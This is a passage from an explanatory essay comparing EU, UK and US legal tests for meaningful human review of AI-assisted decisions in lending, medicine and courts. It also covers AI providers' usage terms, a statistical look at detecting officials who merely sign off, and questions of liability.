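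Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 600. The other reads each applicant's accounts and refuses 60. The score probably counts as a decision at the first bank and probably doesn't at the second, although the software and its label are identical. The court set no percentage, so a bank that refuses 80 can't be sure whether the score counts as a decision there.

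This test can detect when an assistant's role has widened. It would cover a "high priority" label that a busy ward has come to use as a cut-off, whatever the role description permits. The test is harder to apply to a summary than to the probability in the ruling, because investigators can compare a number with outcomes much more easily than they can measure the influence of a missing sentence.

The ruling doesn't bind the UK, which changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions, as long as the people affected can learn about a decision, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions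 that use sensitive data such as health records.

The word "meaningful" rules out a purely formal signature, at least in principle, but leaves a lot open. For example, a loan officer who spends four minutes on each file and overturns one refusal in fifty could argue that this shows real involvement or, if a customer sued, that nearly all the files were clear-cut.

### Medical software and the basis for a recommendation

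US law draws the line in a different place. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains when software that supports clinicians is not a medical device and so avoids device regulation. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
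2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on it.

The third criterion allows software to give a doctor a ranked list of treatments without counting as a device, although the four roles exclude such a list. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, provided that only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. By contrast, the EU's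 draft guidelines don't accept a specific recommendation about a case as preparatory work.

The fourth criterion does the most to keep the doctor in charge. Developers should describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and which data they used. The output should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values. The transfer calculator's list of assumptions would help meet this requirement.

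Applied to the transfer case, the criteria would probably separate the tools as follows:

- The dated file of evidence on transfers is reference information, so it should stay outside device regulation.
- The summary should too, if it reports oxygen readings that a nurse took at separate times. If the software interprets a continuous stream from a monitor, it analyses a pattern and fails the first criterion.
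- The journey-risk calculator is probably a device. The FDA accepts a prediction of future heart problems from a few risk factors, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours, and the ambulance journey takes 90 minutes.

The calculator's problem is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The guidance cites automation bias as the reason for this limit and notes that the bias increases when people must act urgently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved the limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and still doesn't define "time-critical". If a doctor has an hour to decide on a transfer, that decision might or might not count.

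This is the only one of these tests that directly accounts for the reviewer's available time. Its weakness is that it covers what the software enables rather than what the doctor does. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could consult other sources, yet their scores fell when the AI's recommendations contained planted errors. With a language model, a hospital can link each statement in a summary to its source, but it can't fully explain why the model chose those statements and left out others. Covington lists AI among the subjects the revised guidance doesn't address.

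### Judges who use summaries

The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales treats summarising and research differently. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided that the judge checks the summary. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge can't verify independently, and against using it for legal analysis. One reason for the difference is that AI can invent citations. Judges can check a summary against documents they already have, but they need another source to find out whether a case exists.

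Judge Christopher McNall followed this division in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case. Eleven taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to disclose more documents in a dispute over about £15 million. The judge used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a private tool available to judges, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research.

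He also explained that the case suited this approach because it was a procedural application that he decided on paper, with no witnesses and no need to judge anyone's honesty. That reasoning would exclude the print-shop owner's asylum claim, where credibility matters a great deal.

Under a test from an earlier tax case, a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge "brought their own independent judgment to bear". The ruling in *Evans* contains considerable evidence of this. The judge noted that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and concluded that HMRC's search had been inadequate. He ordered a further search, narrowed two of the taxpayers' requests and refused a third for HMRC's internal documents. He described part of this as a middle course between the two sides.

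Written reasons are better evidence than a signature because they show which facts mattered and how the judge weighed them. But a language model can now write such reasons, including a plausible middle course. Readers of *Evans* know where the summaries ended and the judgment began only because the judge told them. He noted that judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, so another judge could use AI as he did, or much more heavily, without disclosing it.

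In *Evans*, each side could also help catch anything important the summaries left out, because it knew its own arguments and could seek permission to appeal if the decision ignored one.

### AI companies' terms

AI companies impose their own conditions by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, medicine and migration without human review. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, health care and finance, Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions before they become final, and requires businesses to disclose that they use AI.

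These terms can apply in countries with no AI law, and an AI company can cut off a customer that breaks them. But they don't specify how much time a review must take or what the professional must read, so a clinic could technically comply by having one doctor approve 300 messages a day. The company also usually can't see what happens after its model returns an answer.

### Could any of these tests catch someone who merely signs?

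Suppose a loan officer approves whatever the assistant's output suggests, without opening the file. The tests would lead an investigator to different evidence.

| Test | Main evidence | How the officer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act exemptions | The tool's purpose | Her conduct doesn't change the purpose |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The tool's design | She could override it but never does |
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | How closely decisions follow the output | A careful officer might have agreed just as often |
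| UK data protection law | Her part in the decision | She describes a review that nobody recorded |
| US medical criteria, applied to a doctor | Whether the basis was open to review | The doctor could have opened the sources but didn't |
| English courts, applied to a judge | The written reasons | A model wrote them |

The data protection tests are the most promising, because they examine what people do with the output. The simplest evidence is how often the officer agrees with the assistant, but this is easy to misread. Suppose that she does check, that she and the assistant each reach the right answer in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

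0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%.

The chance that a careful officer would agree 20 times in a row is then 0.905²⁰, or about 14%, so 20 straight agreements prove little. The chance of 100 in a row is about 1 in 20,000, which should make an investigator suspicious. But if the officer and the tool are each right 99% of the time, they agree in 98% of cases, and the chance of 100 straight agreements is again about 14%. Better tools therefore make it harder to detect an officer who signs without checking, and shared mistakes make it harder still.

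Investigators would learn more from records of what the officer did before she signed. These could include a first view she saved before seeing the output, the documents she opened and the time she spent. If they are missing in case after case, that is difficult to explain away. Planting errors in the output to see whether she catches them would provide more direct evidence. None of the tests clearly requires an organisation to collect all of this, though a bank that wants to prove "meaningful" involvement has good reason to.

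Using AI to search for such patterns could create another legal problem. Under the EU's draft guidelines, software that checks past decisions for unusual patterns can keep its exemption only if it does not evaluate the staff who made them. A tool that scores loan officers on their diligence would probably be profiling them. A bank could avoid much of this problem by having a manager read a sample of files.

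### Who is liable

The person who signs a decision is the easiest to hold responsible for it. Judge McNall accepted responsibility for everything in his decision, including what he had drawn from AI summaries. *AI at the tax tribunal*, published by ICAS, a professional body for accountants, quotes a tribunal's view that the human who relies on AI "bears the responsibility for the accuracy". A doctor who approves a transfer without reading the notes can be negligent, and her employer will often have to pay the compensation.

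A person's signature on a decision doesn't necessarily protect the supplier of the score behind it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that after the SCHUFA ruling the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. An agency can therefore be in breach because of how closely its customers follow its scores. It may not be able to observe this, so it has reason to ask customers how they use the scores and to limit that use in its contracts.

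Suppliers in the EU also face a new product liability directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. This could help a patient harmed by a faulty risk calculator, but not someone who lost only money because a bank refused a loan.

Blaming only the person who signs can leave the cause of the problem in place. If a hospital gives a doctor more cases than she has time to review, she will have to approve some without checking them. The hospital set the caseload and bought the assistant, so a court or regulator should examine those choices as well as her decision to sign.

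The patient's family would usually have to prove that the doctor's failure to check caused the harm. If a careful doctor would also have ordered the transfer, their negligence claim may fail even though nobody read the notes. If the notes held a warning that the summary left out, the family has a much stronger case, provided the hospital kept the summary the doctor saw.
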